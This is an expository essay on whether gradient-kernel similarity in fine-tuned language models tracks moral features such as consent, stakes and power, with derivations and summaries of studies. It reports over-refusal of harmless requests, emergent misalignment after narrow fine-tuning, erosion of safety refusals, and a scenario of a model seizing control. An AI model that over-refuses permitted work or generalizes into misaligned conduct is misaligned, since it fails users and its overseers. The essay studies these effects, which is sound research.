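# Does gradient-kernel similarity in language models track morally relevant features?

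## Gradient kernels and the question about moral features

Fine-tuning trains a language model further, usually on a small set of examples of the behavior its developer wants. Those examples cover a tiny share of the situations in which people will use the model, so much depends on transfer, which is the change in behavior on inputs that were not in the fine-tuning data. According to kernel accounts of fine-tuning, training on one situation changes the model's behavior in another in proportion to how similar the model's gradients on the two situations are before training starts. Which situations have similar gradients is still an open question.

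Suppose a hospital fine-tunes an assistant to refuse requests for a patient's record when the patient has not consented. The hospital wants the model to learn respect for consent, but all the examples are medical, so they could equally teach it to refuse whenever medical records come up. If a bank then adopts the model, the model might not refuse a caller who asks for a customer's account history without the customer's consent. At the hospital, it might refuse a patient's sister who asks for the record after the patient has signed a release, even though it would have handed the record over before fine-tuning.

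### From one training step to a prediction

The symbol θ denotes the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and θ₀ denotes their values at the starting checkpoint, before the fine-tuning under study. The model may already have gone through instruction tuning by then. The mathematics is simplest when a single number measures the behavior of interest. In the hospital case, a natural choice is the behavior margin f(x; θ), the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a reply that releases the record, both given the same prompt x. When f is positive, the refusal is the more likely reply.

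The gradient of f at x is the list of its derivatives, one per parameter. Each entry gives the rate at which the margin would rise if that parameter went up slightly and all the others stayed put. At the starting checkpoint this list makes up the gradient features of the situation, ∇f(x; θ₀). The gradient kernel of two situations is the inner product of their gradient features:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

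In other words, we multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large and positive when the same parameter changes raise the margin on both x and x′. It is near zero when the two margins depend on different parameters, or when positive and negative products cancel out. It is negative when changes that raise one margin lower the other.

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this kernel and showed that it governs how a network's outputs change under gradient descent, including on inputs outside the training set. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2023), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied it to language models that start from pretrained rather than random parameters, where it is usually called the empirical neural tangent kernel.

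Now let the hospital take one step of gradient descent on a single training example x′. A loss measures how far the margin at x′ is from what the hospital wants, and g is the derivative of that loss with respect to the margin. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters is g times ∇f(x′; θ₀). A step with learning rate η therefore changes the parameters by

θ₁ − θ₀ = −η g ∇f(x′; θ₀)

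To find the effect on some other situation x, expand f to first order around θ₀. The change in the margin is roughly the gradient features of x times the change in the parameters:

f(x; θ₁) − f(x; θ₀) ≈ ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ₁ − θ₀) = −η g k(x, x′)

This is the one-step rule. In the hospital's case, the loss falls as the margin rises, so g is negative and −ηg is positive. Every situation with a positive kernel value to x′ therefore moves toward refusal, in proportion to that value. Since η and g are the same for every x, they don't affect the relative size of the moves in two untrained situations. For a single step, the answer to the opening question therefore depends on two kernel values: the one between the training example and the bank request without consent, and the one between the training example and the medical request with consent.

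A real language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so k(x, x′) becomes a matrix. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) splits the one-step change in log-probabilities into three factors: the gap between the model's prediction and the training label, the kernel matrix, and a normalizing term that depends on what the model already predicts at x. If the training label is a refusal and the model already refuses with near certainty, the gap is close to zero, and training on that example barely changes the model's predictions in other situations, however similar they are.

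Ren calls the kernel a "model-specific similarity measurement" and illustrates it with handwritten digits. After one training step on an image of a 4, the network assigns more probability to the label 4 when shown a 9, while its prediction for a 0 hardly changes. Ren rightly notes that this usually agrees with human perception, since a 4 looks more like a 9 than like a 0, but the agreement is about shape. The step made the wrong label more likely for the 9 because the two digits look alike, even though they mean different things. Similarly, the model may respond to the sister with a signed release using an answer learned from a case that looks like hers but differs morally.

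### Many examples, trained to convergence

Fine-tuning takes many steps on many examples. Suppose the examples are n situations, x₁ to xₙ, the linear approximation continues to hold, and the gradient features stay as they were at θ₀. Each step then adds multiples of the training situations' gradient features to the parameters, so the total change is a weighted sum of those features, with weights w₁ to wₙ.

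Under a squared loss, training to convergence brings the output on each training situation to its target. Let r be the column of n gaps, each a target minus the starting output, and let K be the n-by-n table whose entry in row i and column j is k(xᵢ, xⱼ). Meeting all the targets at once requires Kw = r, so w = K⁻¹r. For a new situation x, let kₓ be the column of its kernel values with each of the n training situations, and let kₓᵀ be that column written as a row. Then

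change in f(x) = kₓᵀ K⁻¹ r

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, derived how this linearized model changes throughout training. At time t, (I − e^(−ηKt)) r replaces the gap r in the formula, where I is the identity matrix. If K is invertible, the exponential approaches zero as t grows, leaving the converged form. Jacot and colleagues showed that, before convergence, the model fits fastest along the kernel's largest principal components, the patterns that account for most of the similarity among the training inputs. If topic is such a pattern and consent is not, a short training run will transfer by topic more than a long one will.

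The inverse in the formula makes it more than an average of similarities. A hundred near-copies of one refusal count for about as much as a single one, because K⁻¹ discounts the redundancy. Examples with opposite targets subtract. Take just two training situations: a medical request without consent, whose margin has to rise by one, and a medical request with consent, whose margin has to fall by one. If each has a kernel value of 1 with itself and ρ with the other, the formula reduces to

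change in f(x) = [k(x, without consent) − k(x, with consent)] / (1 − ρ)

Features that a new situation shares equally with both training examples, such as a medical setting, cancel out. Matched pairs can therefore isolate a difference in consent even when the kernel mostly reflects topic, as long as it also reflects consent to some degree. The hospital's data contain only refusals, so the formula has no contrasting example to subtract.

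All of this is an approximation, and whether it holds for a particular run needs to be checked. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel stays constant, but only for infinitely wide networks, and *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) gets close to linear behavior by regularizing the fine-tuning.

### A fact about the checkpoint

Nothing in these formulas refers to ethics. Two situations are similar under the kernel if the same parameters move the output in the same way on both. The kernel value depends on the model's parameters as well as the two situations, so it may differ for another model, or for the same model after more training. Whether two requests are morally alike is a question for argument, and the answer need not match the kernel value computed at a given checkpoint.

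A toy model shows how either result could arise. Suppose the gradient features of each request are the sum of three perpendicular parts. The first is common to all requests for records and has squared length C. The second depends on the topic and has squared length T, and its medical and banking versions are perpendicular. The third depends on consent and has squared length M, and it points in opposite directions with and without consent. The kernel value between the medical request without consent and the bank request without consent is then C + M. The kernel value between the medical requests with and without consent is C + T − M. The bank request gets the larger share of the new refusals exactly when 2M is greater than T.

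Real gradient features may not separate this neatly, but the toy model shows that the answer is a matter of degree and also depends on C. If C is much larger than both T and M, the model drifts toward refusing everything.

### Stakes, consent and power

A moral feature is a property of a situation that bears on what someone should do in it. A surface feature, such as topic, wording, format, length or style, can vary while the moral features stay fixed. The moral features considered here are stakes, consent and power. None of these is a technical term in the work on kernels, so each needs a definition that a person could use to label examples.

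Stakes are the size of the harm or benefit that depends on a decision, and irreversible harm counts for more. In a pair that differs in stakes, for example, a clerk asks the assistant to send a payment before anyone has checked the account number. The payment is $20 in the first version and $2,000,000 in the second.

Consent is agreement by the person whose interests the act affects. It counts only if that person understood the request, was free to say no, and agreed to this act, not just a similar one. In one pair of cases, a man asks a clinic for his sister's test results. She has told the clinic that he may have them in the first case and that he may not in the second.

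Power is control that one party has over another, or would gain through the act, and that the other party cannot easily resist or reverse. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to write to Lee asking to borrow Lee's car. Dana is Lee's neighbor in one version and Lee's parole officer in the other.

Even these pairs do not perfectly isolate a single feature. Lee is less free to refuse a parole officer than a neighbor, so changing the power relationship also changes some of the conditions for consent. A payment of $2,000,000 suggests a different sort of business from one of $20. The clinic pair comes closest to changing only one thing, but its whole moral difference comes from the word "not", so a kernel that tracked wording would treat the two versions as near-duplicates.

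### Two readings of the kernel

On the first reading, gradient similarity groups situations by their moral features, so a request that ignores someone's refusal is close to other such requests, whatever the record is about. On the second reading, it groups them by surface features, so medical requests are close to other medical requests and polite emails to other polite emails. The table shows what each reading predicts after the hospital has trained only on medical requests without consent.

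| New request | If moral features group situations | If surface features group situations |
|---|---|---|
| Another patient's record, no consent | Refusal rises a lot | Refusal rises a lot |
| Bank record, no consent | Refusal rises a lot | Refusal rises little |
| Patient's record, with consent | Refusal rises little, or falls | Refusal rises a lot |
| Bank record, with consent | Refusal rises little, or falls | Refusal rises little |

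Only the two middle rows clearly distinguish the readings. A hospital that tested its model on new medical requests that lacked consent would find that the training had worked, but not why.

Each reading is plausible before any measurement. People in human writing often object because nobody asked for their consent, in settings from medical treatment to borrowing a lawnmower, and a model that predicts such writing well might reuse some of the same parameters across all of them. But topic and phrasing help predict the next word almost everywhere, while consent helps only occasionally, so most of the gradient may well relate to topic.

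Refusal training has a problem closely parallel to the hospital's. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied over-refusal, in which a model trained to refuse harmful requests also refuses harmless ones that sound harmful, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. The researchers fine-tuned three open models on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 1,000 harmful prompts with refusals. The two larger models came to refuse more than 90% of harmful prompts and the smallest about 75%, but refusals of harmless prompts that sounded harmful also rose above 20%. The researchers then tracked a normalized kernel value, computed for the first token of the reply, across 25 harmful prompts, 25 harmful-sounding ones and 25 ordinary ones. Similarity between the harmful and harmful-sounding prompts was high and stayed fairly stable throughout training, and the researchers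 attribute the over-refusal to this similarity.

This partly favors the surface reading. The harmful-sounding prompts share alarming words with the harmful ones but differ in intent, so shared wording does seem to be enough for substantial transfer. Yet the trained models still refused harmful prompts far more often than harmful-sounding ones, so something besides alarming words was separating the two groups. The common part from the toy model also seems to appear here. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing even an ordinary question about how hurricanes form rose to about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. Intent to harm is also a different feature from stakes, consent or power, and a kernel could track one of these well and another poorly.

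### Who relies on the kernel picture, and for what

The kernel entered alignment debates partly as a way to think about ambiguous training data. *Neural Tangent Kernel Distillation*, a post from a 2022 training program in alignment research, starts from an agent that learns to reach a coin which always lies at the end of the level. The data fit the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the end equally well, so which one the network learns depends on its own tendencies. The kernel is attractive here because it gives a way to calculate those tendencies. The hospital's data have the same ambiguity, with consent corresponding to the coin and medicine to the end of the level.

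A more pessimistic inference is that fine-tuning a model on a few examples can unavoidably change its behavior elsewhere. Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues study this problem in *Local Edits, Global Spillover*. Their motivating cases include emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples, and a model that took on a 19th-century persona after training on archaic bird names. They consider the parameter directions spanned by the gradient features of the fine-tuning examples, and ask how strongly moving in each direction disturbs the outputs on a wider population of inputs. They prove, under smoothness conditions and a squared loss, that if even the least disruptive direction has an appreciable effect, fitting the examples must change the outputs on that population by at least a certain average amount, even if the parameters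 stay close to their starting values. In their experiments, overlap between gradient directions predicted the spillover, but distance between inputs did not.

The theorem establishes a result about geometry, but we can conclude less from it about morals. Its measure of spillover is an average of squared changes, so a model that became more careful about consent everywhere could score the same as one that became less careful everywhere. The guarantee also weakens as the number of fine-tuning examples grows, and the experiments used linear and simple non-linear models, not language models. Input distance failed in those models, which is a reason not to assume the surface reading, but this isn't evidence for the moral one because gradients can depart from input distance in many ways unrelated to ethics.

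Other papers use similarity to help explain broad changes in behavior. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) treats emergent misalignment as expected generalization. It measures how far 822 prompts from a public chatbot site are from the training prompts in the base model's internal activations, and relates that distance to how harmful the fine-tuned model's answers are. In models fine-tuned on insecure code, harmful answers were concentrated near the training data, and the open-endedness of the prompts could not explain this. Because the paper compares activations rather than gradients, its result is related to the kernel claim but does not test it. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works with the kernel itself. It defines an alignment score and derives how the score changes during fine-tuning from two things: how far the training data lean toward aligned or misaligned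 responses, and a kernel that spreads this lean from one context to another. The derivation assumes that the kernel's relative structure stays roughly stable during training, but it assumes nothing about what that structure is, so it leaves open whether the kernel tracks morally relevant features.

Lu and colleagues argue that if the starting checkpoint treats two kinds of prompt as similar, the checkpoint should be changed before refusal training. They add a stage that separates the model's internal activations for harmful prompts from those for prompts that only sound harmful, and they prove that under certain assumptions this lowers a bound on the kernel value between the two groups. They report that this reduces over-refusal and preserves the safety benefits. For the hospital, the equivalent would be to separate requests with consent from requests without it before training any refusals.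 But someone has to label the prompts for that stage, so they must already know which distinction the checkpoint fails to make.

Informal arguments about advanced AI extend this picture to the situations that matter most, such as one in which a model could seize control of something important. Developers cannot train a model on those situations, so they train it on small temptations to cheat or overstep. If kernel similarity tracks power and stakes, the small cases are close to the large one, and good conduct should carry over. If it tracks topic and style instead, the large case may be closest to long technical tasks the model practiced for other reasons, and the behavior it learned on those tasks would transfer.

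## Check that the kernel describes the fine-tuning run

The formulas for transfer use gradients from the starting checkpoint, but fine-tuning may take hundreds or thousands of steps from there. If the approximation fails along the way, the hospital could compute every kernel value correctly and still get the wrong forecast for the bank. Anyone using a kernel measurement as a forecast should therefore check it on the same kind of training run.

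Malladi and colleagues define the kernel regime by two conditions, linearization and fixed features. Linearization means that when the parameters change, the output changes by about as much as the gradient predicts. Fixed features means that the gradient stays about the same throughout training. Both conditions are matters of degree, and each has a simple test.

### Testing a run

To test linearization, choose some probe prompts that are not in the fine-tuning data, run the fine-tuning, and keep the parameters from before (θ₀) and after (θ_T). For each probe x, compare two numbers:

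real change = f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ₀)

linear prediction = ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ_T − θ₀)

The probes should include the cases that separate the two readings of the kernel, because a good average can hide large errors on those cases. Suppose the refusal margin on a bank request without consent rises by 3.0, close to the linear prediction of 2.8. The margin on a medical request with consent rises by only 0.5, but the prediction was 2.6. The correlation across a hundred ordinary medical probes might still be excellent, even though the prediction gives these two requests nearly the same increase and the actual increases differ by 2.5. Repeating the comparison at a few intermediate checkpoints shows how far into the run the approximation stays accurate.

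Passing this test is not enough for a forecast, because the linear prediction uses the total change in the parameters, which is unknown until training ends. The kernel formula instead constructs that change from the training examples' gradients at θ₀, which works only if those gradients stay fixed during training. To test this, one can compute the gradients of the training examples and the probes at both θ₀ and θ_T, then make a table of kernel values from each set. A common way to compare the two tables is cosine similarity, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their Frobenius norms. A cosine of 1 means that every kernel value grew or shrank by the same factor.

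A cosine close to 1 can mislead, though. The toy model has four requests, medical or banking, with or without consent. If the squared lengths of the common, topic and consent parts are 10, 4 and 1, and fine-tuning removes the consent part completely but changes nothing else, the cosine between the old and new tables is still above 0.99, because the common part makes up most of every entry. Comparing the cross-topic contrast before and after training is more useful. This contrast is how much more similar two requests from different topics are when they share a moral feature than when they don't. In the toy model it falls from 2 to 0.

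### Fourteen tasks and a fill-in-the-blank prompt

Malladi and colleagues ran both tests on RoBERTa-base, a small masked language model, which fills in a hidden word in a text instead of continuing it. They fine-tuned it on 14 classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or deciding whether one sentence follows from another, with 16 or 64 examples per label. In the sentiment tasks, the prompt is a review followed by "It was" and a blank, and the model chooses between words such as "great" and "terrible".

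They also solved each task by kernel regression, which fits the training labels using the starting kernel and never updates the model. This scored close to fine-tuning on 12 of the 14 tasks, and on 8 of those, fine-tuning consistently stayed in the kernel regime. On movie-review sentiment with 16 examples per label, fine-tuning scored 89.0% and the kernel 88.3%. On sorting questions by type, fine-tuning scored 80.3% and the kernel 56.0%.

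Without a prompt, the kernel trailed fine-tuning by up to 16 percentage points on tasks where the gap was only 3 points with one. Malladi and colleagues' explanation is that a good prompt makes the task resemble pretraining, so the model needs to change only a little. They prove that both conditions hold if, as models get wider, they come ever closer to solving the task before any fine-tuning. The failures fit this explanation, at least in hindsight. The prompt for sorting questions was just a colon, and two of the inference tasks put the word "Maybe" between two sentences, which is ungrammatical. By the same reasoning, the hospital's fine-tuning run is more likely to stay in the kernel regime if it trains an instruction-tuned model on fluent refusals than if it trains the model to output an arbitrary code.

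Malladi and colleagues set the thresholds behind the count of 8 by hand, and the thresholds were loose. Linearization passed if the linearized model recovered half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Fixed features passed if the average relative distance between old and new kernel values was below 2, which at face value lets a typical entry change by more than its own size. These thresholds may be good enough for predicting accuracy on movie reviews, but consent could be a small part of the kernel, so it needs a much finer test.

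Kernel regression can solve a task even when fine-tuning on that task doesn't follow the kernel. This happened with news classification, where fine-tuning with the Adam optimizer left the kernel regime, probably because the learning rate that gave the best accuracy was too large.

### Match the kernel to the optimizer

The inner product of two gradients describes plain gradient descent, but most developers fine-tune with Adam, which rescales each parameter's step. Early in training, Adam behaves roughly as if it moved every parameter by the same amount and used only the sign of each derivative. Malladi and colleagues show that the matching kernel is

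k_sign(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · sign(∇f(x′; θ₀))

where x′ is the training example. This can reverse a forecast. Suppose a model has two parameters, and the gradient features are (10, 1) for the training example and (1, −5) for a new situation. The ordinary kernel value is 10 − 5 = 5, so gradient descent that raises the first margin raises the second too. The sign-based value is 1 − 5 = −4, so Adam lowers it. The sign-based kernel is also asymmetric, meaning that training on A may affect B more than training on B affects A.

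With several examples in a batch, Adam works from their combined gradient. The sign of that gradient generally differs from the sum of the signs of the individual gradients, so one can't simply add up the examples' separate effects. Malladi and colleagues limit their result to early training and point to concurrent work that found no kernel for Adam in general when batches are large.

The kernel also depends on which parameters are trained. Many developers use LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. For plain gradient descent, Malladi and colleagues prove that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the kernel nearly unchanged if full fine-tuning would have been in the kernel regime. A low-rank run with Adam has no such guarantee, so it's safer to take gradients with respect to the LoRA matrices.

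### Staying close to the checkpoint

A developer can also push a run closer to linear by penalizing the weights' distance from the checkpoint. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* adds (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. The paper's bound on the distance grows in proportion to training time without the penalty, but levels off with it. The paper's experiments used RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned with LoRA to judge whether sentences are grammatical (CoLA) and to classify the sentiment of movie reviews (SST-2).

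| Task | Penalty λ | Distance from checkpoint | Gap to linearized model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 0 | 0.96 | 1.47 | 79.7% |
| CoLA | 10 | 0.35 | 1.12 | 79.6% |
| CoLA | 50 | 0.28 | 1.06 | 74.6% |
| SST-2 | 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| SST-2 | 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| SST-2 | 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| SST-2 | 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

On CoLA, a penalty of 10 cut the distance by almost two thirds with hardly any loss of accuracy, but it closed only about a quarter of the gap to the linearized model. On SST-2, a weak penalty cut the distance by more than a third, but the gap widened. So checking that the parameters changed little can't replace the linearization test. The theory also assumes a squared loss and plain gradient descent, while the experiments used cross-entropy and AdamW.

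There is some evidence that kernels stay stable in larger models. In *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tracked an approximate kernel while fine-tuning Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA on financial sentiment. The kernel values changed in size, but their cosine similarity with the starting values stayed above 0.99. The researchers prove that such a run follows fixed-kernel training at a varying speed, plus an error. At a cosine of exactly 0.99, their bound lets the error reach about 14% of the largest change that a kernel of that size could produce. If the common part dominates the kernel, the effect of consent could easily be smaller than that. Their approximation also sums all of the model's outputs before taking the gradient, so its stability doesn't establish that the kernel for a refusal margin is stable.

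Theory also supports using the kernel to describe fine-tuning, but it doesn't settle whether the kernel describes a particular model's run. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if the pretrained transformer decoder is wide enough. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* assumes a weaker form of stability and cites support for it from full fine-tuning of base models over limited training horizons.

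### Reinforcement learning

Developers train many models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check of the final answer decides the reward. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked weights and the log-probabilities of individual tokens during this training in 13 settings, with models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. For most of these weights and log-probabilities, a straight line against training time had an R² (the share of variation that the line explains) above 0.7. In supervised fine-tuning of the same base model, the R² for the weights centered around 0.4.

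The R² measures linearity in time, while the kernel regime requires linearity in the parameters, so the R² can't establish that reinforcement learning stays in the kernel regime and supervised fine-tuning doesn't. Under a squared loss, a model's errors shrink exponentially in the kernel regime, so its progress isn't linear in time. Weights could also drift at a steady rate while the gradient features change. The paper does prove that the update stays close to a fixed direction, the average gradient of successful responses at the start of training, but the proof assumes something like the kernel regime.

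Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, does not assume fixed features and writes each step's effect using the kernel at that step. The analysis splits the kernel into a representation part, which is the inner product of the model's final internal features on two inputs, and a gradient part, which depends on how those features change with the parameters. The features of different samples had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in one model and 0.66 in another. When all the inner products are nonnegative, the representation part of an update for a rewarded token raises that token more than any other in every context, which makes the model more confident everywhere. This effect is much like the common part of the toy model.

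The gradient part of the kernel distinguishes situations better, and it also depends on the output layer. In Tomihari's training run, the output layer moved toward its final values faster than any other part of the model, so the more informative part of the kernel may go out of date first. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes its own training responses, which nobody can list in advance. This makes a kernel from the starting checkpoint a weak basis for a long forecast. Recomputing the kernel at several checkpoints, using the responses the model gives at each one, makes more sense.

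### Small moves can still spill over

A run that stays close to its checkpoint is easier to forecast, but it doesn't necessarily transfer less. Awasthi and colleagues prove this for a squared loss. Consider all directions in parameter space that one can build from the training examples' gradient features, which together form the fine-tuning tangent space. For each direction v of length 1, average (∇f(x; θ₀) · v)² over a wider population of situations x. The smallest of these averages is γ², and γ is the tangent-space overlap. Let r be the column of gaps that training has to close, and let σ be the most that a parameter change of length 1 can alter the training outputs as a group. Then

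½ · average of (f(x; θ_T) − f(x; θ₀))² ≥ c (γ‖r‖ / σ)²

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on the model. The reasoning has three steps. Closing the gaps requires the parameters to move a distance of at least about ‖r‖/σ. Nearly all of that movement lies in the tangent space, because gradient descent adds up training gradients and those gradients barely change during a short move. And any move within the tangent space changes the population's outputs by at least γ times its length, in the root-mean-square sense. The rest of the proof shows that the errors from curvature are too small to undo this.

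A single training example x₁ shows how the theorem relates to the kernel. The parameters can move in only one direction, and the converged formula gives a change of r k(x, x₁) / k(x₁, x₁) at each x. Squaring this and averaging over the population gives exactly (γr/σ)². Squaring removes the sign, so the bound doesn't show which way behavior changes. The theorem also requires the gaps to be small compared with how fast the gradients change, so it applies inside the kernel regime and can't replace a test of whether the run is in that regime.

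Awasthi and colleagues used artificial data with 80-dimensional inputs. They trained each model on a mixture of two populations, A and B, then fine-tuned it on relabeled examples from A and measured the spillover, meaning the changes on B. In one set of experiments, A and B each varied along six directions and shared anywhere from none to all of them. Spillover rose with the number of shared directions, both in linear regression and in a small network with one attention layer. With 100 fine-tuning examples, a penalty on parameter movement substantially reduced that movement, but spillover remained large when A and B shared many directions.

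In another set, A and B had the same center, but the researchers scaled up the variance of B by up to 80 times. Points in B were then farther from the fine-tuning examples on average, and spillover on B grew. This refutes the idea that distant inputs are safe, but not the surface reading. In linear regression the gradient features are the inputs, so larger inputs have larger kernel values, and the kernel measures only the similarity of the inputs. A cosine, which ignores length, would remove this effect. Even the largest of these models was tiny, with an attention width of 80.

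### Can a fixed kernel learn anything new?

A well-known objection to the whole approach is that, unlike networks, fixed kernels don't learn features. The forum post *NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can’t Learn Features* argues this from the infinite-width limit. When a layer has N neurons, a training step that changes the output by a fixed amount changes each hidden neuron by only about 1/√N as much. In the limit, the neurons don't change, so a neuron that detects cars would have to exist before training. According to the post, such a model can therefore hardly benefit from learning one task before another.

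In the comments, johnswentworth replied that useful features might be combinations of many neurons, which could change even if no single neuron does. The post's author conceded that some combinations change but argued that almost all don't, so very little transfer is possible. For example, learning would transfer between two tasks that involve eyes only if the eyes related to the output in the same way in both. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) gives some support to johnswentworth's reply. It shows that whole hidden layers do evolve in the infinite-width limit, although earlier work on single neurons had suggested otherwise.

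The experimental evidence in that exchange favored the objection. The author cited a study in which kernel regression was less accurate than ordinary training by 0.5% on handwritten digits, 13% on a harder set of small images and 18% on part of ImageNet, a large photo collection. The study moved johnswentworth moderately toward the author's view.

But these arguments are mostly about training from random parameters. A language model that is about to be fine-tuned has already learned features in pretraining, and its gradients reflect them. The same exchange cites a study that trained a network normally on one task and then used the trained network's kernel on other tasks. The author took this as a sign that kernels can't learn features by themselves. That may be right, but the study's method is also very close to how people use kernels for fine-tuning.

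The objection still matters when fine-tuning has to create a distinction that the checkpoint lacks. If the checkpoint's gradients are the same with and without consent, a fixed kernel predicts that no amount of training on the hospital's data will separate the two cases. Real training might separate them by changing the features. The fixed-features test should then fail, and that failure would be informative.

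### Updates that bend toward safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data, such as math problems, can weaken a model's refusals. This is puzzling if only a few directions in parameter space matter for safety, since the gradient of an unrelated task should be almost perpendicular to them. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that the gradient may start out perpendicular without the training path staying so. Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the checkpoint and H the matrix of its second derivatives. After a short training time t,

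θ(t) − θ₀ ≈ −t g + (t²/2) H g

If g is perpendicular to the safety directions, the first term causes no movement along them. But Hg can still point partly along them, and then the movement grows with t². Springer and colleagues assume that the model starts at an optimum for the safety behavior, so the damage grows with the square of the movement. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least as fast as t⁴.

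This counts against forecasts that use only the average gradient, but it is less clearly a problem for the kernel. Even if the gradient features never change, the contributions of two training examples along a safety direction may cancel out at first, then stop canceling once the model has fitted one example better than the other. The path then bends, and the converged formula accounts for this correctly because it uses a separate gradient for each example. It does not account for bending caused by changes in the gradient features. A hospital that finds no average similarity between its training set and some safety behavior should therefore look at the examples one by one, and then test whether the gradient features stay fixed.

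Springer and colleagues did not test the bending itself, and they did not compute the curvature term because it required too much computation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how far the weights had moved along safety-sensitive directions. This score needs the weights after training, so it describes a finished run. With full fine-tuning, the weights moved further for bad medical advice and risky financial advice than for harmless data, and models trained on those datasets also gave more harmful answers. With LoRA, there was no clear relationship.

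*Safety Subspaces are Not Distinct* challenges the premise that safety has its own separable directions in the weights. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) finds that training examples with conflicting gradients are sufficient but not necessary to damage safety. It traces the damage to sharper curvature, mostly in a transformer's late MLP modules, which process each token separately. A test that pools all parameters could miss a change in those modules, so it's worth comparing gradients layer by layer too. Researchers studying emergent misalignment, where the change in behavior is large, have also compared gradients before and after training.

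### When to measure

A kernel forecast should be checked with a short pilot run that uses the planned optimizer, learning rate and trainable parameters. The forecast is worth making if the linear prediction's error on the probes is smaller than the difference you want to detect, and if the cross-topic contrast keeps its sign and most of its size. The pilot has to change the model about as much as the real run will. Otherwise, meeting these conditions is only weak evidence that the forecast will hold for the real run.

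If the pilot fails, a lower learning rate, fewer steps or a penalty on distance from the starting checkpoint may help, but only if the real run will use them too. Otherwise, one option is to recompute the kernel at several checkpoints and use each result only for the next stretch of training. A kernel from the starting checkpoint still shows how that checkpoint groups situations and what the first few steps will do. To find out how the model behaves after a long run, it's better to train it and test it.

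Computing time also matters. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, a kernel on 32 examples took about 4 minutes to compute for a large set of customer reviews, while fine-tuning took almost 13 hours. On CoLA, the kernel took 33 seconds and fine-tuning only about 3 minutes, so one might as well train the model.

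## Choose and compute the similarity score

Two reasonable ways of scoring gradient similarity can rank the same situations differently, because the score depends on which output we differentiate, how we scale the gradients, and which tokens and parameters we include. Researchers should make these choices before seeing the results, since otherwise they could probably find support for either interpretation of the kernel. The choices should also fit the score's purpose. A score used to forecast a training run has to match what the optimizer will do, while one used to show how the starting checkpoint groups situations should leave out anything unrelated to the grouping, such as text length.

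### Which output to differentiate

The simplest option is a logit, the score that the model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. In the hospital case, this could be the logit of "Sorry" at the start of the reply. But probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a parameter change that raises every logit equally has no effect on behavior. The gradient of a single logit still fully reflects such changes, so two situations can look similar because of changes that don't affect the reply.

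Another option is the loss on a whole response, usually its negative log-probability. Training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behavior, typically uses this loss. As in the one-step rule, the gradient of this loss is the gradient features times a loss factor, g, which isn't part of the kernel.

To see what the loss factor does, suppose the model can only refuse or release the record, and it refuses with probability p. The loss on a refusal is −log p, and its gradient is −(1 − p)∇f, where f is the behavior margin. The inner product of two loss gradients is then

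(1 − p)(1 − p′) k(x, x′)

Suppose a training example has the same kernel value with two new requests, but the model refuses one with probability 0.99 and the other with probability 0.5. The loss-based score is fifty times higher for the second request, only because a refusal there would be more surprising. Cosine similarity would remove this factor if there were only two possible replies, but it can't fully remove it for real responses, because surprising tokens weigh more in the sum over tokens and so change the gradient's direction.

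Yeh, Taly and colleagues found this problem in a toxic-comment classifier (*First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, 2022). For each test comment, they ranked the training comments by the inner product of last-layer loss gradients. On average, the top 100 shared 49 comments with a ranking by the loss factor alone, but only 22 with a ranking by similarity alone. One training comment was among the 20 strongest positive or negative influences on 39 of 40 test comments. If the same few situations are neighbors of almost everything, the score is probably measuring surprise.

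The loss can also confound a study of consent. If each situation is paired with its correct reply, every case without consent ends in a refusal and every case with consent ends in compliance. The gradients may then group by consent even if the model ignores consent, because refusals resemble other refusals. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) found that gradient similarity follows the format of the answer much more than the task, so this risk is serious.

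A behavior margin between declining and acting avoids most of these problems. Every situation gets the same two replies, such as "No, I won't do that" and "Yes, I'll do that." If each reply is a single token, the margin is the difference between two logits, so equal shifts cancel and the margin doesn't depend on how surprising the replies are. Longer replies bring back some of that dependence, so short ones are better. The model might also never write either reply on its own, so it's worth averaging over several pairs of replies and checking that the margin agrees with what the model does when it writes freely.

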